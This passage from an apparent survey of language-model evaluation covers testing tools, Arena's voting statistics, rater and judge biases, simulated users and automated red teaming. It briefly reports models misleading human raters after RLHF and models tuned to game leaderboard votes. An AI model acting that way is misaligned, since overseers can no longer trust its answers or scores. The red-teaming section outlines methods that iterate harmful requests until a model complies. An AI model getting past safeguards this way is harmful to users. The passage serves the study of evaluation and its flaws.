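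CheckList is easiest to use when the output is a label or a short answer. An invariance test on a chatbot requires someone to judge whether two different long answers are equally good. Researchers have nevertheless continued to adapt software testing to newer models. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) applies such testing to in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and discusses CheckList among the related tools.

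### AdaTest and its successor

Users of CheckList still have to think of the tests themselves. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which gives much of this work to a language model. The user provides a few tests and the language model proposes similar ones. The user discards invalid proposals, marks whether the model under test passes the others, and sorts them into topics. The language model uses this feedback to propose more tests. Once developers have found enough bugs, they repair the model, for example by training it further, and resume testing.

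Ribeiro and Lundberg report that AdaTest made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs across eight tasks. But in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) report that users could not easily steer its proposals towards a failure they suspected. They built a successor, AdaTest++, after watching six experienced researchers of algorithmic harm as they tested a sentiment classifier.

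These experts tended to start from known weaknesses, such as negation and sarcasm, and then form theories about the failures they saw. For example, when the classifier labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one expert suspected that the happy first half had misled it, which suggested many related tests. Rastogi and colleagues turned such strategies into editable requests, so that less experienced users can ask the language model for sentences that follow a given pattern. They also added an overview of the topics covered and a "Not sure" label.

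Six employees of a technology company then used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each. Three looked for bias in a Microsoft sentiment classifier, and three looked for wrong answers from a chatbot based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They found an average of 0.83 failures a minute. Earlier studies had reported 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList and 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest, so AdaTest++ was not clearly faster than its predecessor. The comparison is loose because participants in the earlier studies started with a specific topic and some tests.

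The language model generated 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the chatbot. In the chatbot task, the same model wrote the tests and answered them, so it may have rarely proposed questions on subjects it had no information about.

Participants also found the chatbot harder to judge than the classifier, marking an average of 6.3 tests as "Not sure" compared with 1.6. Some of the recorded failures are debatable. One was the chatbot's reply that the best band was probably Radiohead, which Rastogi and colleagues interpret as a possible preference for Western culture.

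### EvalGen and changing criteria

People who test a generative model need test questions and criteria for a good answer. EvalGen, a tool presented in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), helps them write these criteria and turn them into automatic checks. For each criterion, it generates several checks, either short programs or instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of outputs by hand, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with these grades.

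In a qualitative study, users generally supported this approach, but their criteria changed as they graded. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* calls this criteria drift. For instance, a developer might start out wanting short answers, then see one that omits an essential warning.

Criteria drift could distort a robustness test. If a developer grades all the answers to the original questions first and becomes stricter before grading the answers to the reworded ones, the rewording will appear to have lowered the model's performance. The developer could prevent this by grading the two sets mixed in random order, and could also regrade the early answers once the criteria have settled.

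### What practitioners do

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they used benchmarks, or why they had decided against them. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy. The 19 included a nurse and a venture capitalist. Sixteen were men, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks and social media, so the sample does not represent the whole industry. The interviews covered benchmarks in general rather than robustness.

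All the participants used benchmarks to compare models, and a bad score influenced them more than a good one. When a score dropped, a team might look for a mistake or even end a project, but a higher score did not mean that a model was ready for release. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is little help in judging which of two people is healthier.

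Researchers often accepted a higher score as enough evidence of progress. People in product and policy usually did not, because they needed to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use. Some built their own benchmarks. One company tested everything by hand because the improvements it cared about were too subtle for automatic scoring. People were most satisfied with benchmarks when the score closely matched the task, as with the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong.

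Even participants who liked their benchmarks also wanted human testing. They thought it revealed things automatic tests missed, particularly in how models interact with people. It also stays useful when a new kind of model makes existing benchmarks too easy. But hiring people to assess outputs is expensive, so most of this testing consisted of developers trying out their own models. That is quick and cheap, but developers know how to phrase requests so that the model understands them, and their users may not.

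Some participants brought in outside experts. One participant who worked in policy let experts change the rubric for grading answers and immediately see how the grades changed, which is similar to what EvalGen does. Hardy and colleagues recommend involving such experts in designing benchmarks.

### Question banks, deferral and data agreements

Tocchetti and colleagues found no study of how practitioners deal with robustness in their daily work. They propose a bank of the questions practitioners ask when they try to make a model robust, like the one Liao and colleagues had already made for explainability. Researchers could use it to see where their work does not help practitioners.

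Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) did something similar for robustness audits, which judge whether the evidence supports a claim of robustness. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, they derived 43 requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, about components that outside suppliers control. However, people readily agree with requirements that sound sensible, and the researchers have not yet tested whether following the requirements improves a real audit.

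Another proposal is to let a model pass uncertain cases to a person. A separate filter can redirect them before they reach the model, a check can redirect them afterwards based on the model's confidence, or the model can learn "ask a person" as a possible answer. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and 60 of them are among the 200 cases where it is least confident. If people take over those 200, the model makes 40 mistakes in the remaining 800, and its error rate falls from 10% to 5%.

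Researchers have developed many such methods for ordinary machine learning, but Tocchetti and colleagues found only a few that dealt with robustness. Deferral works only if the model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, so a model that is confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs will not defer on them.

The survey also discusses Shen's proposal for "trust contracts", written agreements on the tasks and data a model is meant for. A contract for the animal classifier might cover daylight photographs of one adult cow or camel. Tocchetti and colleagues say there is no adequate way to formalise such contracts. Formalising one is especially hard for a chatbot, since its users can type anything.

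Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to examine more modest robustness claims. Each claim specifies a system, the conditions, the acceptable behaviour and the standard it must meet. For example, a hospital might claim that its chatbot gives the correct dose for at least 99% of questions with up to two typos. An auditor can test that claim, but would have to repeat the test whenever the model or its users change.

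### Do experts test only what they expect?

Experts may look only for the failures they already have in mind, and studies of these tools give some support to this objection. In the CheckList experiment, people without guidance tested fewer than half as many capabilities as those who had it. With AdaTest++, two participants who suspected that the chatbot was bad at arithmetic did not save the questions it got right. The saved questions therefore don't show how often it failed, since 20 failures could have come from 25 questions or from 400.

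Another participant asked for sentences that showed bias against Mormons, to find out whether the classifier was biased. But the classifier could label such a sentence negative because its content is hostile. As Rastogi and colleagues point out, the participant should also have tried unbiased sentences about Mormons.

Tools can partly counteract this tendency. CheckList's list of capabilities widened the search, and the Microsoft team added others. AdaTest++ sometimes led to unexpected findings, as when a participant investigating one problem noticed that the chatbot kept repeating the question as its answer. But a list reflects its designers' expectations, and a language model's proposals depend on its training data and the user's requests.

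Comparing several experts' results can indicate how much they have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If two experts find $n_1$ and $n_2$ distinct failures and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If two experts each find 10 failures and two of these are the same, the estimated total is 50. Together they have found 18, so about 32 remain. In the AdaTest++ study, the six participants created 27 topics of their own and only two overlapped, which suggests that more testers would have found more problems.

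The formula assumes that the experts search independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. Two experts with the same training might each find 10 failures and have eight in common. The estimated total would then be 12.5, and since they have found 12 different failures, their search would look almost complete. To make the estimate more trustworthy, an organiser could pair a domain expert with somebody who has a different background, such as a nurse with a patient.

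## How reliable are human ratings and votes?

The largest human evaluation of generative models is Arena, a public voting site that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. On 22 November 2026, the site's text ranking covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

### How votes become a ranking

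A simple win rate would favour models that had mostly faced weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, as developers do in RLHF, but with one score per language model instead of one per answer. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that Arena counts each win or loss twice, and each tie as one win and one loss.

Arena displays the scores on the Elo scale from chess. If one model leads another by $D$ points, its expected share of the votes between them, with ties split equally, is

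$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

In the November ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points, so voters should prefer Carbon about 51% of the time. Even with a 222-point lead over Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, Carbon should be preferred only 78% of the time.

The margin of error depends on the number of votes. For a model with $n$ votes against opponents of similar strength, the 95% margin is roughly

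$$\frac{680}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}.$$

This gives a margin of about 10 points for 4,273 votes, which matches what Arena lists for a Google model with that many votes. Arena would need about 9,500 votes on those two models alone to distinguish a 7-point lead from a tie.

Arena handles such uncertainty with a "rank spread", the range from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is the rank the model would have if its true score were at the top of its margin of error and every other model's were at the bottom. The worst is the rank it would have in the opposite case. One Meta model was in third place with a score of 1511 ± 6, but its rank spread ran from first to eighth.

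The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that preferences are consistent across models. Suppose a third of voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same score and wrongly predict an even split in every pairing.

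Arena also has to link all the models through votes, directly or through shared opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. When old models disappear before new ones arrive, fewer votes connect the two groups, which makes comparisons between them less reliable.

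### Does the ranking measure robustness?

Arena's votes have one clear advantage over the benchmarks that use artificial typos and paraphrases, which is that people type their own questions in their own words. A high score therefore means that a model's answers appealed to voters across a wide range of natural inputs. New questions arrive every day, so a model can't easily memorise the test. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper presenting the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

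Average satisfaction is a poor measure of rare failures. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one gives a dangerously wrong answer to 1% of prompts, and voters always notice. That model gets 49.5% of the votes against the other, which lowers its score by only 3.5 points. Distinguishing this from chance would take about 38,000 votes between the two models, or about four times as many if voters notice only half of the dangerous answers. Each vote also counts the same, no matter how harmful the rejected answer is.

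Arena's votes don't show how stable a model's answers are for a single user. A model that always wins on programming questions and always loses on medical ones can have the same score as a model that wins and loses unpredictably on both. Separate rankings by subject can reveal the first model's pattern. But Arena users don't systematically ask a model the same question in different wordings, so the votes can't show how often rewording a question makes a good answer worse.

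Arena publishes a separate ranking for conversations with several turns, which is closer to the problem that Laban and colleagues studied, but it has much less data. In one table from Arena, the leading model had only 605 votes and a margin of error of 25 points. Arena has also added a ranking for alignment, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. It covers failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have completed a task, which voters who see only the final answers could easily miss.

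### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues combined data on about 2 million votes from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

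The best of several scores is likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose a developer submits several equally good versions, and each one's measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of $s$. The best score will exceed the true one by an average of about $1.5s$ with 10 versions and $2.2s$ with 50. With 3,000 votes per version, $s$ is about 6 points, so luck adds an average of about 10 points with 10 versions and 14 with 50.

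In its reply, Arena gives a similar estimate of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from their simulations, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The objection is fair, because gains that large require real differences in how much voters like the versions, not just luck.

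Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who could publish only the higher score would still benefit from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

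The lucky part of a score shrinks as new votes arrive. If Arena keeps the old votes, an 11-point bonus in a score based on 3,000 votes falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The 6.6-point bonus remaining at that stage is nearly as large as the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026.

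If voters really do prefer a model, its advantage lasts. Arena considers this a benefit of private testing, which helps developers find their best model. Willison, a software developer and blogger, found Arena's first response disappointing because it did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but one of the scores. The disagreement is partly about what "best" means, since the version voters like most may not be the most accurate or reliable.

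The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Both accounts could be true, since a policy open to everyone still favours companies that know about it and have many versions to test.

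Access to Arena's data can also help developers. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of Arena's. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena replies that a language model, not people, judged this test. The experiment therefore cannot show how many points a company would gain on Arena, but it suggests that developers can adapt a model to the kind of question Arena's visitors ask. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same concern about models that overfit to the formats and subjects popular there. Such a model may disappoint people who ask for other things, and this would not show up in Arena's votes.

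Arena reached $100 million in annualised revenue from paid evaluations in June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Its customers include AI laboratories whose models it ranks. This is a good reason for Arena to publish enough data for outsiders to check its scores, although it is not evidence that money affects them.

### How few votes decide first place

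Huang and colleagues used data Arena had released to find how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores exactly. The recalculation confirmed every reversal they report, but their method may miss cases where removing fewer votes would have been enough.

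| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena made two versions of GPT-4 swap places in the ranking. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because the Bradley-Terry model assigns them a very low probability.

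These figures describe the worst case. Removing two votes at random would almost never have changed the order, and the basketball result shows that close contests are fragile in sport too. The finding mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied. If a model had 4,300 votes and led by 7 points, erasing its lead would require removing nearly 90 of its ordinary wins, or about 2% of its votes.

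MT-bench held up much better than Arena. Huang and colleagues think this is because experts rated answers to 80 carefully designed questions, whereas anyone can vote on anything on Arena. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models. Gaps between six models tend to be wider than gaps between dozens, and wider gaps take more votes to reverse.

Dishonest votes can also distort rankings. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues, who found that a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million could change the top of the ranking. Another group showed that an attacker can often recognise which model wrote an answer, and so knows which one to vote for. A careless vote has less effect than a dishonest one. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, two models moved by up to five places.

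### What sways raters

Even honest and careful raters may reward the wrong qualities. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this problem, examined the effect of a confident tone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive, and cites other studies for similar effects of flattery and length.

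Checking a claim takes effort, but anyone can see at a glance that an answer is long, well organised and confident. These qualities often accompany good answers, so a rater who relies on them will be right much of the time. They stop being a reliable guide when developers train models to produce them whether or not the answer is correct. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers harder for people to detect.

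Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, criticises Arena more harshly. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about as many as if the votes had been random, and it describes voters choosing impressive answers over accurate ones. If that figure were typical, Arena's votes would contain almost no information about quality as Surge AI judges it, which is hard to reconcile with Arena ranking recent models far above those from 2023. The criticism is more plausible for close contests between strong models, where both answers may be correct and style is the most visible difference. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in persuading developers to pay for expert raters.

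Its example of Llama 4 Maverick is more convincing. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned a version of this model for Arena, and when asked the time, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Singh and colleagues add that nobody guaranteed that the leaderboard version was the one the public could use.

Style matters for robustness tests because changing the prompt can change the style of the answer. For example, if a user writes in a casual tone, the model may reply more briefly. Raters who like long answers would then score the reply lower, even if it contained everything the user needed.

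### Repeating a human evaluation

If a human evaluation is reliable, another laboratory should get a similar result when it repeats the study. In the ReproHum project, Belz and colleagues set out to repeat published human evaluations of language systems, but found most of them unsuitable. Papers often left out important details, some of the original researchers did not answer questions, and the experiments frequently had flaws.

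A paper might report that three people rated each summary for fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. To repeat the study, another laboratory also needs the exact instructions, the order of the summaries, the raters' backgrounds and pay, and the rules for excluding careless answers. If one laboratory tells raters that a single grammatical error rules out a 5 and another does not, the two averages will differ even if the raters agree about every summary.

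Arena's scores stay fairly stable over time. ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists the ten leading text models in mid-October 2026. By 22 November, none of their scores had moved by more than 5 points. However, the November scores include most of the October votes, so they are not an independent repeat. Cohere's two identical copies are closer to one, because each copy collected its own votes. Their scores differed by 17 points, which is about what chance would allow with margins of around 20 points on each score.

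A result can also be consistent but wrong. If voters always prefer confident answers, repeating the vote with new voters will produce the same biased ranking. A repeat is more informative if it tests whether the result holds when something that should not matter is changed, such as the page layout or the population the raters come from.

### Error and genuine disagreement

Two people may rate the same answer differently because at least one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. Researchers can most easily tell which is the case when the task has a known answer.

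Wen and colleagues gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. The readers had a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments) and a model's argument for one of the answers. Other people had established the correct answers without a time limit. Before the model was trained with RLHF, the readers were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second task, two people's judgements of whether the same computer program was correct had a correlation of only 0.63.

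Adding raters improves accuracy only modestly when the task is this hard. If each rater has a 59% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority vote of five is right only 67% of the time. If all five fall for the same misleading argument, the vote doesn't help at all. Giving one person more time, or a tool for checking the answer, may be a better use of the money.

Other disagreements reflect different purposes rather than mistakes. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used ratings of generated images that people had judged for use as a phone background, on a T-shirt or in a slide presentation. A realistic picture of owls may suit a presentation but look out of place on a funny T-shirt. Collins and colleagues averaged the ratings across purposes, which was reasonable for predicting general appeal. But a user with only one of these purposes would learn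 little from the average.

If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a model that always answers briefly will score about 70 Elo points higher than an equally accurate but wordier one. That gap is much larger than the one between first and tenth place in November. The scores would not show that the lower-ranked model is better for 40% of users.

Some of these differences come from the people who organise the rating. Ziems and colleagues point out that annotators' own standpoints shape what a model learns to value, but that managers and clients usually decide which values annotators should apply. If annotators are told to prefer cautious answers, high agreement may only show that they followed instructions.

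Asking raters to score the same answer again a few weeks later can help show why they disagree. If raters often contradict themselves, the likely cause is carelessness or a vague question. If they are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they probably apply different standards. Researchers can also ask raters to explain their ratings. A rater who missed a factual error will usually change the rating when someone points it out, but a rater who finds jokes inappropriate in medical advice will not.

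### More items or more raters

An organiser with a fixed budget has to choose between rating more answers and having more people rate each one. Suppose $n$ answers get $k$ ratings each. Let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance in quality between answers and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between ratings of the same answer. If the ratings' errors are independent, the variance of the model's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nk}.$$

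The total number of ratings, $nk$, is fixed, so the second part stays the same however the organiser divides them among answers. The first part shrinks as the number of answers grows, so the average is most precise when each answer gets only one rating and as many answers as possible are rated.

Collins and colleagues used about 5,000 images with nine raters each, or 45,000 ratings in total. If the variance between images and the variance between ratings of the same image both equal 1, the average rating has a standard error of about 0.015. Rating 45,000 images once each would reduce it to about 0.007. Even if the variance between ratings were nine times the variance between images, rating more images once each would still be more precise, with a standard error of about 0.015 compared with 0.020.

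There are good reasons not to go that far. With only one rating per answer, nobody can see where people disagree, and a harsh rater looks the same as a bad answer. New items also cost money, especially in a robustness test, where somebody has to check that each altered prompt keeps its meaning. If preparing an item costs as much as $c$ ratings, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

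$$k = \sqrt{c \, \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_a^2}}$$

ratings per item. If the variances are equal and an item costs as much as four ratings, the best number is two.

The number of raters also matters. If ten people provide all 45,000 ratings and their severity varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, this alone adds a standard error of 0.3 / √10, or about 0.095. That is about six times the 0.015 calculated above, and having the same ten people rate more images would not reduce it. When the same people rate two models, their severity largely cancels out of the comparison, but a shared preference for long answers does not.

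Asking each person for more detail is not always worthwhile either. Collins and colleagues compared reward models trained on people's overall ratings with others trained on separate scores for qualities such as realism or distortion. For the same assumed cost, the models trained on overall ratings predicted people's judgements better. However, another model had produced the detailed scores, so the experiment does not show whether detailed ratings from people would have helped more. Detailed feedback did help in a second, artificial experiment, where the researchers knew which qualities determined the overall rating.

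### Which faults better design can remove

Selective publication is the easiest problem to fix. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish the score of every version a developer submits and limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. Requiring voters to log in and limiting how often they vote would make manipulation harder, though attackers could still use many accounts.

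Organisers can reduce the influence of style statistically, for example by adding the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry model, so that part of a long answer's success counts as an effect of length rather than quality. This can overcorrect when an answer is longer because it contains a necessary warning. Asking raters to check the facts first and judge the style separately avoids that problem but takes more time.

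Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are and sending specialised prompts to people with the right knowledge. Both would help with questions that only some people can judge. They would help less when even experts cannot check an answer in the time available, and confidence is a poor guide if a persuasive answer has misled the rater.

More votes cannot resolve a real difference in what people want. An organiser can report results for separate groups, but a hospital that must choose one chatbot for all its patients still has to decide whose preferences matter most. Rare failures are also hard to detect with any realistic number of votes. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and raters recognise every such answer, they would need to read about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

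## Can models stand in for human evaluators?

Researchers now often use language models in place of people in evaluations. A model judge replaces a human rater, a simulated user replaces a person who works with the model, and automated red teaming replaces human adversaries. These substitutes save time and money, but their results are useful only to the extent that they resemble those people would have produced.

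### Model judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two main ways to use a model judge, which can pick the better of two answers or score a single answer. Comparing every pair of models becomes impractical as the number of models grows, since 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 models make 4,950. Single scores avoid this problem, but they may miss subtle differences and can shift when researchers change the judge.

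To check a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same outputs. The share on which they agree can be misleading. If people pass 90% of answers, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. For the judge that passes everything, both are 90%, so kappa is zero. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites a comparison of 54 judges that used kappa together with correlation.

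A model used as a judge can agree with people most of the time and still rank other models badly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a model's pass rate by up to 10 points. Leading models often differ by just a few points, but 90% agreement by itself guarantees the right order only for models more than 20 points apart, because the judge might overstate one model's rate by 10 points and understate the other's by 10.

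A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can even reverse their ranking. For example, a judge might know the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and mark a model's answer as correct when it matches its own. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and Model B gets them right plus 15 more. On the 15 questions A gets wrong, it gives the same answer as the judge, because each question has only one wrong answer. The judge therefore marks 95 of A's answers as correct and only 85 of B's, although A has 85 right and B has 95.

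Judges also have preferences that have little to do with quality. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a test of five judges, an answer's style had a much larger effect than the order of the answers. Three judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred concise ones, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a strong preference for length in cheap judges and none in frontier ones. But in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which covers 12 kinds of bias, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several of them. These studies used different judges and tests, so researchers cannot assume that a new or expensive judge is unbiased.

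The examples in a model judge's prompt can also change its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the examples shown to a judge that accepts or rejects answers. When most examples were acceptances, the judge became so lenient that measured accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark. An equal excess of rejections did not lower the score in the same way. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers.

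### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that receives a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and talks to the model under test as a customer would. The simulated patients in medical tests did not predict how badly real people would do, but *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) points out that until recently few studies had compared simulated and real users directly.

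Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared human and simulated customers on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service for an airline and a shop that normally uses a simulated customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customers, with three conversations for each task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The customer service agent was always GPT-5.2.

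People and simulators wrote very differently. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the role of the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

To measure similarity, Zhou and colleagues calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

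for each behaviour, where $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is people's. For politeness, GPT-4o scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. They combined such scores with measures of how often the agent succeeded and how the customer rated it. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not consistently better simulators.

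The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The upper figure is the highest of 31, so luck probably inflates it, but the agent also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the four models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions, not to greater realism. An evaluator therefore cannot correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed number of points.

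The difference between simulated and real users matters especially for robustness because short, vague and irritable messages are natural perturbations. Simulators tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, whereas a real customer might write only that she needs help with a return. A simulated test can therefore easily miss a model's failure to ask for these details.

People and automatic measures also disagreed about how well the conversations had gone. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than the participants did. τ-bench checks whether the agent left the company's database in the expected state. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants were not necessarily right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that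 company policy forbids. But earlier audits had found errors in the benchmark's tasks and scoring.

The participants were acting out instructions, so they were also imperfect stand-ins for customers. A customer about to lose their own money may be less patient. Most participants were English speakers in the United States, and the findings may not extend to other groups or to tasks such as programming.

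Better instructions alone may not fix the simulators. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings and tested it on 50 tasks, some behaviours became more humanlike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds.

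### Automated red teaming

In automated red teaming, a program writes the attacks. It may use a language model to revise a harmful request after each refusal, or search for a string of characters that makes the tested model comply. Automation saves time and expert labour, and is also meant to cover kinds of attack that people overlook, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026).

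Researchers usually compare automated and manual attacks by their success rates on the same challenges. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated attacks did better on most challenges, particularly those that required systematic exploration. Manual attacks sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning. The data came from user sessions, and people who write programs to attack a model may also be more skilled, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

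*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons for caution. Human attackers range from beginners to experts, so an average can understate what the best of them can do. An automated method may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a human, so success per attempt is a poor basis for comparison. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that red teaming has no standard definition of success.

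Comparing the distinct weaknesses that people and programs find would be more informative. If people find 20 weaknesses, a program finds 50, and 8 appear on both lists, the program has found more than twice as many but missed 12 (60%) of those that people found. An organisation that dropped its human testers would miss those 12.

The program also needs some way to decide whether an attack has worked, and this is usually a model judge. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran five attack methods against four open-weight models and used a judge to pick out the replies that seemed harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these replies on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, at least partly compliant and therefore harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round, but its counts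 and the distribution of ratings support the lower figure.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. This result may overstate their error rate on replies in general, because the sample left out those that the first judge had considered safe, including most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. The four judges were also specialised safety models rather than the strongest general models of 2026. But published success rates count the replies flagged as harmful, so errors on them matter a great deal.

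Repeated attempts make the problem worse. One of the methods, Best-of-N, may try up to 10,000 variations of a request. If a judge wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} > 99.99\%.$$

A model that never complied would then almost certainly appear to have failed. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. They recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request rather than stopping at the first.

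### When the substitute has the same faults

A model that replaces a human evaluator adds noise if its mistakes differ from the tested model's, but it can hide the tested model's mistakes if it makes the same ones. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, shows how this can happen with images. Its method uses a set of three foundation models to check whether an altered photograph still shows the same thing, which people would normally do.

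A program alters a photograph in small steps, each chosen to make the tested model more likely to misclassify it. After every step, the three foundation models vote on what the picture shows. The program continues as long as the majority still gives the original label, for up to 50 steps, and otherwise goes back to the last accepted version. The robustness score is

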